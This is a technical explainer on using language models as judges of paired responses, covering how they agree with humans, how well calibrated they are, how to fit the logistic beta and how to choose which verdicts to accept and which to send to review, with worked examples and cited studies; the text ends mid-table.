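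A judge can look better than people when its agreement with the majority is compared with how often two people agree, because individuals also match the majority more often than they match each other. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people compared arguments for persuasiveness. The judge matched the majority on 72 percent of pairs, while two people agreed on only 56 percent. But on average, 65 percent of the people rating a pair were on the majority side.

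A fairer test removes one person from the group and compares how often the judge and that person each agree with the rest. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the judge did at least as well as the removed person in 84 percent of these comparisons.

Filtering the labels makes people seem more unanimous than they are. The HelpSteer papers measure this with weighted kappa, which takes the distance between two labels into account:

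weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared distance between the raters' labels) / (average squared distance expected by chance).

For HelpSteer2-Preference, weighted kappa was 0.489 on the raw labels. It rose to 0.843 after the team kept only the three closest labels and dropped pairs with widely split labels, and to 0.878 without the zeros. HelpSteer3's published 0.890 also comes from filtered labels, so it does not measure how often two annotators would agree on a new pair.

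Weighted kappa is useful for comparing magnitudes, but it can't replace a comparison of signs. The squared distance from +1 to −1 is 4, the same as from +1 to +3, so the measure penalizes a disagreement about the winner no more than a disagreement about how much better the winner is.

A benchmark can also fail to separate good judges from mediocre ones when human disagreement limits how high a judge can score. On MT-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with people on 84.1 percent of pairs and Claude Opus 4.6 on 84.8 percent. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is correct, Llama scored 66.4 percent and Claude scored 95.6 percent.

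### How agreement varies by domain

A judge's agreement with people on one kind of material may not hold on another. Wedgwood and colleagues compared GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with human choices on 27,734 pairs from three general datasets, leaving out prompts with an objectively correct answer. The judges agreed with people on 68 to 70.5 percent of pairs. On two Reddit forums, one for academic advice and one for legal advice, GPT-5.1 agreed with users on only about 30 percent of pairs.

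Random verdicts would agree with human preferences 50 percent of the time, so noise can't explain GPT-5.1's 30 percent. Reversing all its verdicts would raise agreement to about 70 percent. Wedgwood and colleagues attribute the low agreement to differences in taste. On the legal forum, for example, users often liked responses that pointed to outside resources, while GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured them.

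Reading the human labels with the wrong sign would produce the same pattern, including the apparent differences in taste, because those differences are derived from the same labels. Nothing in the study shows that this happened, but anyone who finds agreement far below 50 percent should first read a few pairs and check which response each label marks as preferred.

On the general datasets, the three judges agreed with each other about 82 percent of the time, much more often than they agreed with people. The judges may share preferences that differ from people's. The same pattern would also appear if all three judges usually sided with the majority of people and the human labels came from individuals who often didn't. In either case, agreement among the judges is weak evidence that people would agree with them.

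Judges also do poorly when the responses differ in an unusual way. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the same answer that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. It kept ties as a third label because readers may well not care where the advertisement appears. The best of eight judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, matched the human label 48 percent of the time when the advertisement was marked as sponsored and 50 percent when it was not.

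The dataset has only one human label for each question about a pair, so the limit that human disagreement places on a judge's score is unknown. It must be higher than the judges' scores, because a small Qwen model trained on other labels from the dataset reached 51 and 56 percent. Part of the judges' error was systematic. Ai and colleagues estimated how strongly each rater favoured the four possible positions, with scores that add up to 1. For marked advertisements, the end of the answer scored 0.36 for people and 0.85 for Claude.

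Even within one domain, agreement depends on which pairs you choose. In Zheng and colleagues' data, it rose from about 70 percent for evenly matched models to nearly 100 percent for very unequal ones. A test set full of lopsided pairs will make almost any judge look good, so the test pairs should be about as closely matched as those the judge will compare later.

### When raters see the same differences but weigh them differently

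Two raters can agree about the qualities of two responses and still choose different winners. In *JudgeProfile*, 19 judges compared two home workout plans. All 19 rated plan B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer about insight rated plan A more insightful. But 8 judges preferred one plan overall and 11 preferred the other.

The study models a judge's choice as a weighted sum of such attributes. If A is one unit more insightful and B is one unit more specific, a judge that weights insight at 0.8 and specificity at 0.5 has log-odds of 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3 in favour of A. A judge with the weights swapped has log-odds of −0.3 and prefers B.

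People, like the judges, agree more often about attributes than about overall choices. Seven people compared 23 pairs and agreed on 92.3 percent of the questions about attributes but only 62.1 percent of the overall choices. The researchers had selected 21 of the 23 pairs because the judges disagreed about them, so 62.1 percent is not an estimate of how often people agree in general. On the full collection of 50,013 pairs, 21 judges agreed on 88.2 percent of the attribute questions and 74.0 percent of the overall choices.

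Judges disagree about some attributes more than the averages suggest. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more harmful 91.5 percent of the time, but on which was more factually accurate only 64.2 percent of the time. Differences in how judges weight the attributes can't explain their disagreement about accuracy.

When a judge disagrees with your raters, it is worth asking the judge about separate attributes before replacing it. The researchers kept each judge's answers about attributes and fitted new weights for those answers to each dataset's reference labels. Some of the labels came from people, and others came from AI models or benchmark answer keys. Average agreement with the labels on new pairs rose from 66.5 to 72.0 percent, and all 21 judges improved. On the three datasets where the researchers varied the number of labels, most of the gain came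 from the first 128 to 256 labels.

### Does the magnitude show how divided people are?

A judge's sign can match the majority preference even when its magnitude doesn't show that many people disagree. The October 2026 study *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* offers encouraging evidence on this. The study drew 300 comparisons between answers from AI tutors, and two of its authors labelled the same 204. They read a description of a student and chose the answer they thought the student would prefer. The judge, gpt-6-luna, had the same information and answered 16 times per comparison, with the order and labels of the answers varied. The study converted the 16 choices into a probability, which could not exceed 0.9.

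| Judge's probability for its favourite | Comparisons | The two authors agreed | Expected from the judge's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 38 | 55% | 52% |
| 0.7 to just under 0.9 | 78 | 63% | 68% |
| 0.9 | 88 | 82% | 82% |

The two authors' agreement was 27 points higher in the bottom row than in the top row, a difference of about three standard errors if every comparison is independent. Up to four comparisons share a student and a question, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. The 8-point difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance.

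One of the two authors had written the student profiles, and both were guessing at someone else's preference. Their disagreements often arose because the profile left the answer unclear, not because they had different tastes. The judge was less confident on questions that two careful readers found hard, but the experiment doesn't test whether the judge can tell that a response will divide the public.

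Older evidence on differences in taste is less encouraging. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024; a different Zhang from the BayesJudge author) studied individual annotators' labels from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. On 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, annotators disagreed about the winner and at least one had more than a slight preference.

Annotators mostly disagreed for reasons other than carelessness. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the divided pairs and found that differences over the right amount of detail contributed to the disagreement in 38 percent of them in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2. Errors in the responses contributed in 14 and 24 percent, respectively. In other pairs, people disagreed because the prompt could be read in more than one way. For the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response described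 the server's qualities and the other began to act like a command prompt.

The tested judges consistently picked a winner on pairs where human annotators disagreed. This penalised models that asked for clarification or refused a risky request, even though some annotators preferred those responses.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the magnitude of reward models' preferences. The models predicted similar gaps between two responses whether annotators agreed or disagreed about which was better, even when they were trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's. One large reward model, Skywork, gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.84 where people agreed on a winner and 0.76 where most judged the responses tied.

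The two studies can both be right. The 2026 judge had a description of the person it was judging for, and the magnitude of its verdicts came from repeated answers under different orders and labels. The 2024 judges had to choose the better response without being told who it was for, so a judge could give a confident verdict by one standard even when readers' standards differed. The models are also two years apart, and neither study tests whether a current judge can identify pairs on which people disagree because of taste.

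You can test this with the individual labels from your own task. Sort the pairs into groups by the judge's magnitude and work out how often two people agree in each group. If k of n people choose A on a pair, the share of rater pairs that agree is

(k(k − 1) + (n − k)(n − k − 1)) / (n(n − 1)).

The chance that two of the five people agree is 0.4 for a 3–2 split, 0.6 for a 4–1 split and 1 for a unanimous vote. (Squaring the vote shares gives too high a figure for a split vote, such as 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 for 3–2, because it counts each person as agreeing with themselves.) The next step is to average these figures within each magnitude group. If two people agree 80 percent of the time on pairs with large magnitudes and 55 percent on pairs with small ones, the magnitude gives some indication of how divided people are. If the average is about the same in every group, it doesn't, even if the judge's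 signs usually match the majority.

It also helps to ask people how sure they are, because an unsure person may disagree with the judge for no strong reason. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a judge and human annotators chose which of two stories was closer to a third. They agreed 95 to 97 percent of the time when both were confident, and less often when only the judge was confident.

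## Turning the magnitude into a probability

Sorting pairs by magnitude can show that people agree more about pairs with larger scores. To act on a single score, you also need to know how often people choose the option it favors. A +2 might mean that people choose A 60 percent of the time or 90 percent of the time, and you can't tell which from the score alone.

### Calibration needs a named standard

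A judge's probabilities are calibrated if, among the pairs for which it gives A a probability of 0.8, A wins 80 percent of the time. The winner can be the answer one person votes for, the answer that gets the majority of several votes, or the correct answer.

A claim that a judge is "well calibrated" means little until you know the standard it was compared against. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer A and the judge reports 0.70. That is exactly right as the probability that a single person prefers A. A majority of five people would choose A 84 percent of the time, so against that standard 0.70 is 14 points too low. If the standard is factual correctness and A is popular but wrong, the probability should be close to zero.

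The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Sort the pairs into bins by the probability of the judge's preferred response, and compare the average probability in each bin with the share of pairs on which that response won:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of pairs in the bin) × |average probability − share won|.

Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to the item it prefers on 120 pairs and is right on 78 of them (65 percent), and assigns 0.9 on another 80 pairs and is right on 60 (75 percent). Weighting each gap between probability and accuracy by its share of the 200 pairs gives an error of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09.

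The calibration error has no sign, so *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) also reports overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy. In the example, overconfidence is 0.72 − 0.69 = 0.03, much less than the calibration error of 0.09, because underconfidence in one bin offsets overconfidence in the other.

A judge that reports 0.69 for every pair and is right on 69 percent of them has a calibration error of zero, even though its magnitude can't separate easy pairs from hard ones. Small samples also produce some error by chance. With 50 pairs in each bin and a true rate of 70 percent, a perfectly calibrated judge would still show an error of about 0.05.

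### The logistic map

The simplest way to turn a signed score s into a probability is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βs)).

A score of zero gives a probability of 50 percent, and the positive number β sets how quickly the probability moves away from 50 percent as the magnitude grows. A score of +2 gives 73 percent with β = 0.5 and 88 percent with β = 1.

To fit β, you need pairs that people have labelled. The best β maximizes the sum of the log probabilities that the formula gives to the responses people chose. Any logistic regression program will find it if you switch off the intercept.

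Suppose people side with the judge on 60 of 100 pairs with magnitude 1 and on 80 of 100 pairs with magnitude 3. The magnitude-1 pairs alone give β = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, and the magnitude-3 pairs alone give β = ln(0.8/0.2)/3 = 0.46. Fitting all 200 pairs together gives β = 0.45, which predicts 61 percent agreement at magnitude 1 and 80 percent at magnitude 3. The standard error is about 0.08, so the 95 percent interval for β runs from about 0.30 to 0.61. The probability that people agree with a +2 verdict could then be anywhere from 65 to 77 percent. With 1,000 labels in the same mix, that range narrows to about 68 to 74 percent.

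When the signed score is the difference between the logits for A and B, the map is temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the logits by a fitted number T. In this case, β = 1/T.

### Eight judges and one scale

Kargi and Salinas tested this map on human votes from LMArena 100K, a subset of the Chatbot Arena data. Each of eight judges scored about 25,000 pairs drawn from 55 models, using the six graded criteria (factuality, clarity, adherence to the instructions, helpfulness, completeness and fluency). The prompt described what a 1, 4, 7 and 10 meant on each criterion. They averaged the signed scores over both orders.

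The magnitude helped predict whether the judge agreed with the voter. On pairs where both picked a winner, they agreed 53 percent of the time when the magnitude was small and 85 percent when it was above 4. But the raw scores were on the wrong scale for probabilities. For Qwen3-32B, setting β to 1 gave a calibration error of 0.14, while fitting β gave a value of 0.50 and an error of 0.03.

The table gives the fitted β for each judge and what it implies.

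| Judge | Average magnitude | β | Probability for a score of +2 | Score needed for 75% | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.08 | 0.36 | 67% | 3.1 | 0.04 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 1.56 | 0.38 | 68% | 2.9 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.49 | 0.41 | 69% | 2.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.40 | 0.46 | 72% | 2.4 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.51 | 0.50 | 73% | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 1.55 | 0.54 | 75% | 2.0 | 0.06 |
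| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.34 | 0.58 | 76% | 1.9 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.62 | 0.60 | 77% | 1.8 | 0.10 |

A +2 from DeepSeek corresponds to a probability of about 67 percent, and a +2 from Qwen3.5-27B to about 77 percent, although both judges followed the same prompt. DeepSeek spreads its grades more widely, so a two-point gap from it is weaker evidence. Magnitudes from different judges can't be compared or averaged until each is converted using that judge's own β.

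The probability in the last row, for Qwen3.5-27B, may be too high. Kargi and Salinas report that this judge's actual agreement was about ten points below the fitted probability in every bin. That shouldn't happen on the pairs used for the fit, because the fitting procedure chooses β so that the gaps, weighted by magnitude, cancel out. They also give the judge's agreement on decided pairs as 60.8 percent in one place and 74.5 percent in another. The check may have used different pairs from the fit, or a different rule for ties. If the ten-point gap is real, a +2 from Qwen3.5-27B means about 67 percent, the same as from DeepSeek. The other seven judges still range from 67 to 76 percent, so the warning about comparing judges applies even without Qwen3.5-27B.

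The standard in this study is a single human vote for a winner. Voters called about 40 percent of the pairs ties, and Kargi and Salinas left those pairs out of the fit. When they included the ties and counted each as half a win, β fell to about 56 percent of its former value. DeepSeek's β would then be about 0.20, and a +2 would mean a probability of 60 percent instead of 67.

Both figures can be right. If 40 percent of voters call such a pair a tie and 67 percent of the rest choose A, then A gets about 40 percent of all votes and B gets about 20. Counting half the ties for A gives 60 percent. The larger figure is useful for predicting which response a person will choose if they choose one, and the smaller for predicting an average result that includes ties.

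The judge's grades and its stated verdict can also conflict. On 11.6 percent of the decided pairs, the judge chose the response it had given lower grades. If your judge supplies both, it's best to decide which one determines the sign before you fit β, and to use the same one afterwards.

### What a single β cannot repair

With any positive β, a positive score gives A a probability above 50 percent and a negative score gives it one below, so the fit can make a wrong verdict less confident but can't reverse it. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* proves more generally that a correction that always rises with the score can't change which response comes out ahead, except by breaking ties.

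The map also assumes that a score of zero means an even chance. If a judge favours whichever response comes first and you have scores from only one order, that assumption is wrong, and changing β can't correct it. Averaging both orders largely solves the problem. Length bias needs a separate term. One experiment in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) corrects a small Llama judge's probabilities with 47 measurements, including the log-odds, the word counts, the difference in length and the identities of the two models. Such a correction can match people's votes more closely, but it needs more labels, and the terms for model identity don't help with a model that wasn't in the labelled data.

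A single β also can't add information to magnitudes that have none. Kargi and Salinas repeated their test on ComparIA, a French-language site where people compare models, and found that agreement barely rose with the magnitude for two Qwen judges. The fitted β for these judges dropped to 0.13 and 0.14, which puts nearly every probability close to 50 percent. Qwen3-32B also changed its winner on 46.8 percent of the pairs when the order changed. A fit like this is a reason to find another judge or prompt.

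A single β also does not fit every kind of pair in a mixed sample. A judge's probabilities might be ten points too high on coding questions and ten points too low on casual chat. If the pairs with the same stated probability are split evenly between the two, the errors cancel and the judge looks calibrated. If you then use it only for code, every probability is ten points too high. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) makes the related point that calibration on the original mix of pairs does not guarantee calibration on the pairs selected for judging.

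The logistic curve may have the wrong shape. It approaches 100 percent as the magnitude grows, but people may still disagree about one pair in seven however large the score is. Isotonic regression avoids this by fitting a series of steps and assuming only that agreement never falls as the score rises. *Quantiles, Not Points* cites another 2026 study in which isotonic regression came closest to the distribution of human labels. The paper proposes matching percentiles instead, so that a judge's score at its 90th percentile becomes the human rating at the 90th percentile. That suits grades for single responses, but it produces a human-style rating rather than a probability that A wins. With a few hundred labelled pairs, the logistic curve is safer to start with, because the steps of an isotonic fit can fit noise.

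### Why a borrowed β may be wrong

The value of β depends on the units of the score. If every score is multiplied by ten, β must be a tenth as large to keep the probabilities the same. Kargi and Salinas tested how closely this rule holds for real judges by rerunning three of them on up to 5,000 pairs with different grading scales.

| Grading scale | Fitted β across the three judges |
|---|---|
| Six criteria, 0 to 1 | 4.42–4.89 |
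| Six criteria, 0 to 5 | 0.79–1.05 |
| Six criteria, 1 to 10 | 0.42–0.52 |
| Six criteria, 0 to 100 | 0.037–0.051 |
| One overall grade, 0 to 10 | 0.28–0.43 |

β only roughly follows the width of the scale, because changing the scale also changes how a judge grades. Asking for one overall grade gave a lower β than asking for six grades on nearly the same scale. You therefore can't calculate the new β from the old one with much precision.

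*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026), an open-source program for running judges on common benchmarks, nevertheless uses the same default for every judge. The judge grades each answer from 0 to 10, and the program converts the difference into a probability with β = 0.3. A difference of 1 becomes 57 percent, a difference of 2 becomes 65 percent, and the largest possible difference becomes 95 percent, which is near the lower end of the range in the last row of the table above. At a difference of 4, the default gives 77 percent, while the fitted values give between 76 and 85 percent. The default is a reasonable starting point for a quick benchmark, but the study does not test its calibration for individual judges.

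The same study shows that a single vote is a noisy standard. Its authors labelled 200 comparisons in French and English, and their kappa was only 0.2. On a separate English sample, kappa between the judges and the voters ranged from 0.08 to 0.17. No conversion from magnitude to probability can make verdicts on such pairs both confident and calibrated.

β can also change with the collection of prompts, even when the judge and grading scale stay the same. Kargi and Salinas refitted β on a newer LMArena collection and on ComparIA.

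| Judge | LMArena, original | LMArena, newer | ComparIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.14 |

With GPT-OSS-120B's original β, a +2 on the French votes converts to a probability of 76 percent, while the refitted β gives 68 percent. For judges other than the two Qwen models, reusing the old β made little difference to the final ratings of models, but in a decision about one pair, the error isn't averaged out over many comparisons.

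Splitting the data too finely can also make the fit unreliable. β averaged over the judges stayed within the range of the original fits for seven languages with plenty of votes, but varied widely for languages with few. Kargi and Salinas recommend one pooled value over a separate fit for each language.

### Asking for a probability or reading the tokens

So far the magnitude has come from grades. You can also ask the judge to state a probability, or you can read one from its tokens. Eddie Landesberg compared these options on 490 pairs in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. In one condition, the prompt asked, in effect, how likely A was to be better than B. In the other, the probability came from the tokens "A" and "B". The table compares the average probability in each bin with how often A won.

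| Probability that A is better | Written: average | Written: A won | Tokens: average | Tokens: A won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The average error was 0.12 for the written probabilities and 0.27 for the token probabilities. In the top bin, the token probability for A was 98 percent, but A won 61 percent of the time. A preference for one slot can't explain this, because the token probabilities were also much too extreme at the other end, where they favoured B. Landesberg's explanation is that a judge restricted to answering "A" or "B" commits to one of them, and the token probability measures that commitment.

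These errors are unweighted averages over the five bins, whereas expected calibration error weights each bin by the number of pairs in it. Most token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8, where the gaps were large, so a weighted error would probably be higher than 0.27. The sample is also small. If the pairs were spread evenly, each bin would hold 98, and the share won in each would have a margin of error of about ten points. The gap between 98 and 61 percent is far larger than that, but the differences among the middle bins could be mostly noise.

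The experiment also used an unusual standard. The winner of each pair was the response with the higher reference score in a dataset from earlier work, and Landesberg collected no new votes. The comparison shows which method tracked those scores better, and it would be worth repeating with fresh votes.

Token probabilities can still be useful when their raw calibration is poor, because you can fit β to them as well. In Landesberg's data, bringing 0.98 down to 0.61 takes a β of about 0.11, and bringing 0.03 up to 0.31 takes about 0.23. No single β does both exactly, but any value between those two would remove most of the error at both ends.

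Li and colleagues tried such a correction on two older models and compared the results with the distribution of preferences among simulated annotators, described below. The table also gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome. It is lower when a judge is calibrated and when its probabilities separate winners from losers.

| Source of the probability | Gemma-2-9B, calibration error | Gemma-2-9B, Brier score | Qwen-2.5-7B, calibration error | Qwen-2.5-7B, Brier score |
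|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written, no reasoning | 0.118 | 0.162 | 0.185 | 0.228 |
| Written after reasoning | 0.087 | 0.145 | 0.169 | 0.197 |
| Share of 30 repeated answers | 0.137 | 0.151 | 0.208 | 0.221 |
| Tokens | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.210 | 0.213 |
| Tokens, rescaled by one fitted number | 0.083 | 0.122 | 0.153 | 0.165 |
| Written, after special training | 0.088 | 0.095 | 0.102 | 0.110 |

Before rescaling, written probabilities were again better calibrated than token probabilities, though by much less than in Landesberg's test. After rescaling, token probabilities were better calibrated. Asking for a written probability is the better choice unless you have labels, in which case both are worth rescaling so you can keep whichever does better on new pairs.

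### How overconfident judges are

Confidence looks even less reliable when the standard is a correct answer to a hard question. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 350 JudgeBench pairs. They measured confidence in three ways, using the judge's own statement, agreement across ten repeated answers, and token probabilities. GPT-4o was poorly calibrated on all three, with errors of 0.39, 0.47 and 0.45 respectively. The most accurate judges were much better calibrated. Qwen3-235B chose correctly on 77 percent of the pairs, and its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.12.

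Part of the measured overconfidence probably comes from the scoring. Some models were scored as right far less than half the time (20 percent for Mistral-Nemo), although guessing between two responses would be right about half the time. JudgeBench usually has the judge compare each pair of responses in both orders, and a strict version of this procedure counts the judge as right only if it chooses correctly both times. A judge that guessed independently in each order would then be scored as right 25 percent of the time, while its token confidence could never be below 50 percent.

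Results for Llama 3.3 70B suggest how large this effect is. Tian and colleagues report 42 percent accuracy and an error of 0.47, so the model's average confidence was at most 89 percent. In Norman and colleagues' test, described earlier, it scored 66 percent on JudgeBench. With the same confidence and that accuracy, it would be overconfident by at most 23 points instead of 47, which is still a lot. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

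Overconfidence also grows with difficulty. Michael and colleagues asked 11 models to answer questions and state how sure they were. On average the models were 88 percent confident and 79 percent correct. On easy science questions they were underconfident. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they gave themselves a 34 percent chance of being right, but the true chance was about 10 percent. The models were mostly answering questions rather than judging pairs, but they also tended to be overconfident in one task where they rated answers supplied by someone else. A β fitted on easy pairs is therefore likely to give overconfident probabilities on hard ones.

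### Training a judge to report the split

Instead of correcting a judge's output, one can train the judge to produce better probabilities. Li and colleagues did this in two ways with the same budget of 50,000 labels. In one, they collected ten labels for each of 5,000 prompts and trained the judge to write down the share that preferred B. In the other, they collected one label for each of 50,000 prompts and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The most successful reward was

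reward = 1 − (p − y)²,

where p is the judge's probability for B and y is 1 if the annotator chose B and 0 if not.

This reward is highest on average when the judge reports the true split among annotators. If 70 percent of them prefer B, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.5, and 0.30 for reporting 1. The judge can learn the split from many single votes, without being given the percentage. The second method worked better, probably because the judge was trained on ten times as many different prompts.

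Rescaling token probabilities gave Gemma a slightly lower calibration error than any of the trained versions. The trained judges still had much better Brier scores because their verdicts agreed with the majority more often. Gemma's agreement rose from 81 percent with token probabilities to 87 percent with training, and Qwen's rose from 74 to 86 percent. Adjusting β can't produce this gain because it can't change a verdict's sign.

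In these tests, however, Gemini-2.5-Flash simulated the annotators, with a randomly chosen persona for each run. Only PandaLM, a test set with three annotators per comparison, had human labels. The trained Gemma judge matched the human majority there 73 percent of the time, against 66 percent for GPT-4, but the study measured only verdicts there, not probabilities, so it is still unknown whether the training calibrates a judge to a human population. Training also requires access to the model's weights and, as *Quantiles, Not Points* notes, has to be repeated when the domain, the grading instructions or the underlying model changes.

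### A procedure

1. Write down the standard and the rule for ties. "The probability that one of our support staff prefers A, given that they pick a winner" is specific enough.

2. Draw a random sample of the pairs the judge will actually face, score them in both orders and have people label them. About 1,000 labels narrow the meaning of a +2 to a range of roughly six points. Set aside a third of the prompts, with all their pairs, for testing.

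3. Sort the remaining pairs into about five bins by magnitude and calculate agreement in each. If agreement doesn't rise with the magnitude, change the judge or the prompt before fitting anything.

4. Fit β, and plot the curve against the bins. If the largest magnitudes are consistently below the curve, try isotonic regression or cap the probability at the level you observed.

5. Apply the fitted map to the pairs you set aside. Report the calibration error, the overconfidence and the number of pairs in each bin. With 300 pairs in five equal bins, an error of 0.05 is about what chance would produce for a perfect judge. Check important types of prompt separately, since their errors can cancel in the total.

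6. Store β with the judge's exact version, the prompt, the grading scale and the date. Fit it again when any of these changes or when the judge starts on a new kind of task. If you can't afford a full refit, a hundred new labels will at least reveal a large shift.

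## Using magnitudes to accept verdicts and to rank models

Suppose a judge has compared 10,000 pairs of customer-support replies and you can pay people to read 2,000 of them. The magnitudes can help you choose which 2,000 pairs people should read and which verdicts to accept without review. If the replies come from several competing models, using the magnitudes can also change how the models rank. A magnitude can work well for one of these uses and badly for the other, so it makes sense to test it separately for each.

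### Accepting verdicts up to a chosen error rate

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a way to accept as many verdicts as possible while keeping the share of wrong ones below a limit, such as 10 percent. A verdict is wrong if the human label names the other response. The method has five steps.

1. Judge the pair in both orders and read the token probability that A is better each time, say 0.98 and 0.90.

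2. Average the two probabilities, which gives 0.94.

3. Convert the average p into entropy, a measure of uncertainty: entropy = −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]. It is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.69 when p is 0.5. Here it is 0.23. If the two orders had given 0.98 and 0.30, the average would be 0.64 and the entropy 0.65.

4. Take a set of pairs that people have labelled, and find the highest entropy cut-off at which the number of wrong verdicts, plus one, is no more than 10 percent of the accepted verdicts. If a cut-off accepts 200 labelled pairs, at most 19 can be wrong. The extra one allows for the next pair, which might also be wrong.

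5. Accept a new verdict if its entropy is at or below the cut-off, and send the pair to a person if it isn't.

Entropy falls steadily as p moves away from 0.5, so sorting pairs by entropy is the same as sorting them by the magnitude |2p − 1|. The rule in step 4 also works with other measures of uncertainty. If you can't get token probabilities from your judge, you can use the magnitude of its signed score, averaged over both orders.

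Badshah and colleagues tested four older judges on MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena, using 1,000 random splits into labelled and new pairs. When every verdict was accepted, the judges were wrong on 12 to 27 percent of pairs. With a 10 percent limit on error, the average error among accepted verdicts was 9.7 to 9.9 percent for every judge and dataset, and the share of verdicts accepted ranged from 25 to 98 percent. The table shows how quickly that share falls on MT-Bench when the limit is stricter.

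| Limit on errors | Accepted, Qwen2.5-7B | Accepted, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| 10% | 24.6% | 54.3% |
| 15% | 55.6% | 79.0% |
| 20% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
| 25% | 99.1% | 100% |

To help decide which verdicts to accept, a magnitude must separate right verdicts from wrong ones, and even a well-calibrated magnitude may not. One measure of this is how often a randomly drawn right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. With the judges' written confidence, this happened 45 to 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, even though written confidence often had the lowest calibration error of all the measures tested. It happened 69 to 82 percent of the time with the averaged token probabilities.

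The limit holds only if the new pairs and the labelled pairs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. A new type of prompt or a new model can break this assumption. Even when the assumption holds, the limit applies to all accepted verdicts together. As with calibration, verdicts on one type of prompt can be much less reliable than average.

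Badshah and colleagues' 10 percent limit also doesn't cover accepted verdicts on pairs that people would call ties, because they removed those pairs. You can't do the same with pairs nobody has labelled. To cover ties, you would need to keep them in your labelled set and decide whether a verdict for either side counts as an error.

### A stricter guarantee and a chain of judges

An average error of 9.8 percent over 1,000 splits can include many splits with errors above 10 percent, and in practice you have only one labelled set. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, give a stronger guarantee that, with their usual settings, at least 90 percent of labelled sets will produce a cut-off that keeps the true error below the limit.

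Their method begins with a very strict cut-off and relaxes it in steps. At each step, it calculates a 90 percent upper confidence bound on the error rate from the number of accepted verdicts and how many of them are wrong, and it stops before the bound exceeds the limit. With 200 accepted pairs and a 10 percent limit, this allows 14 errors, compared with 19 in SCOPE. Allowing five fewer errors protects against a labelled set that by chance contains unusually few errors.

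Jung and colleagues also compute confidence differently. They prompt the judge five times, each time with five examples of one human annotator's choices, and average the probabilities. If these simulated annotators disagree, confidence is low. The method tries the cheapest judge first. If a judge's confidence is too low, the pair goes to a stronger judge, and if the strongest judge's confidence is also too low, the method gives no verdict.

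On Chatbot Arena data, with a target of 85 percent agreement with people (excluding ties), the chain gave verdicts on 63 percent of pairs and met the target in 91 percent of 1,000 trials. GPT-4-Turbo, its most expensive judge, gave only 17.5 percent of those verdicts. Picking the loosest GPT-4-Turbo cut-off that met the target on the labelled set covered 61 percent of pairs but met the target on new pairs in only 54 percent of trials. The guarantee also held when the labelled and new pairs came from different models, which is some evidence that a new model alone needn't break it.

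Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels per pair to see what the chain rejected. On average, 90 percent of people agreed with the majority on accepted pairs, and 82 percent did on rejected ones. A single person's label is therefore less reliable on the pairs you send to people, so it is worth spending some of the saved money on asking several people about each.

### Likely errors and costly errors

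Both methods control how often the accepted verdicts are wrong and ignore how much each mistake costs. The benefit of sending a pair to a reliable reviewer is

expected gain = chance that the verdict is wrong × cost if it is wrong.

Suppose a judge slightly prefers one of two nearly identical restaurant descriptions. The verdict has a 45 percent chance of being wrong, but a mistake would lower quality by 1 point on a 100-point scale, so the expected gain from review is 0.45 points. The same judge strongly prefers one of two answers about a drug dose. This verdict has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, but a mistake would lower quality by 40 points, so the expected gain is 4 points. A cut-off on the magnitude would send the restaurant descriptions to a person and accept the verdict on the drug dose.

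Landesberg measured this difference in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. A GPT-5 judge separately graded four responses to the same prompt, and the program chose the one with the highest grade. The gain from review was how much better the best response was than the chosen one, according to a stored reference score that stood in for the reviewer. Landesberg checked which measures of uncertainty predicted this gain on 500 prompts.

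| Measure of uncertainty | Correlation with the gain from review |
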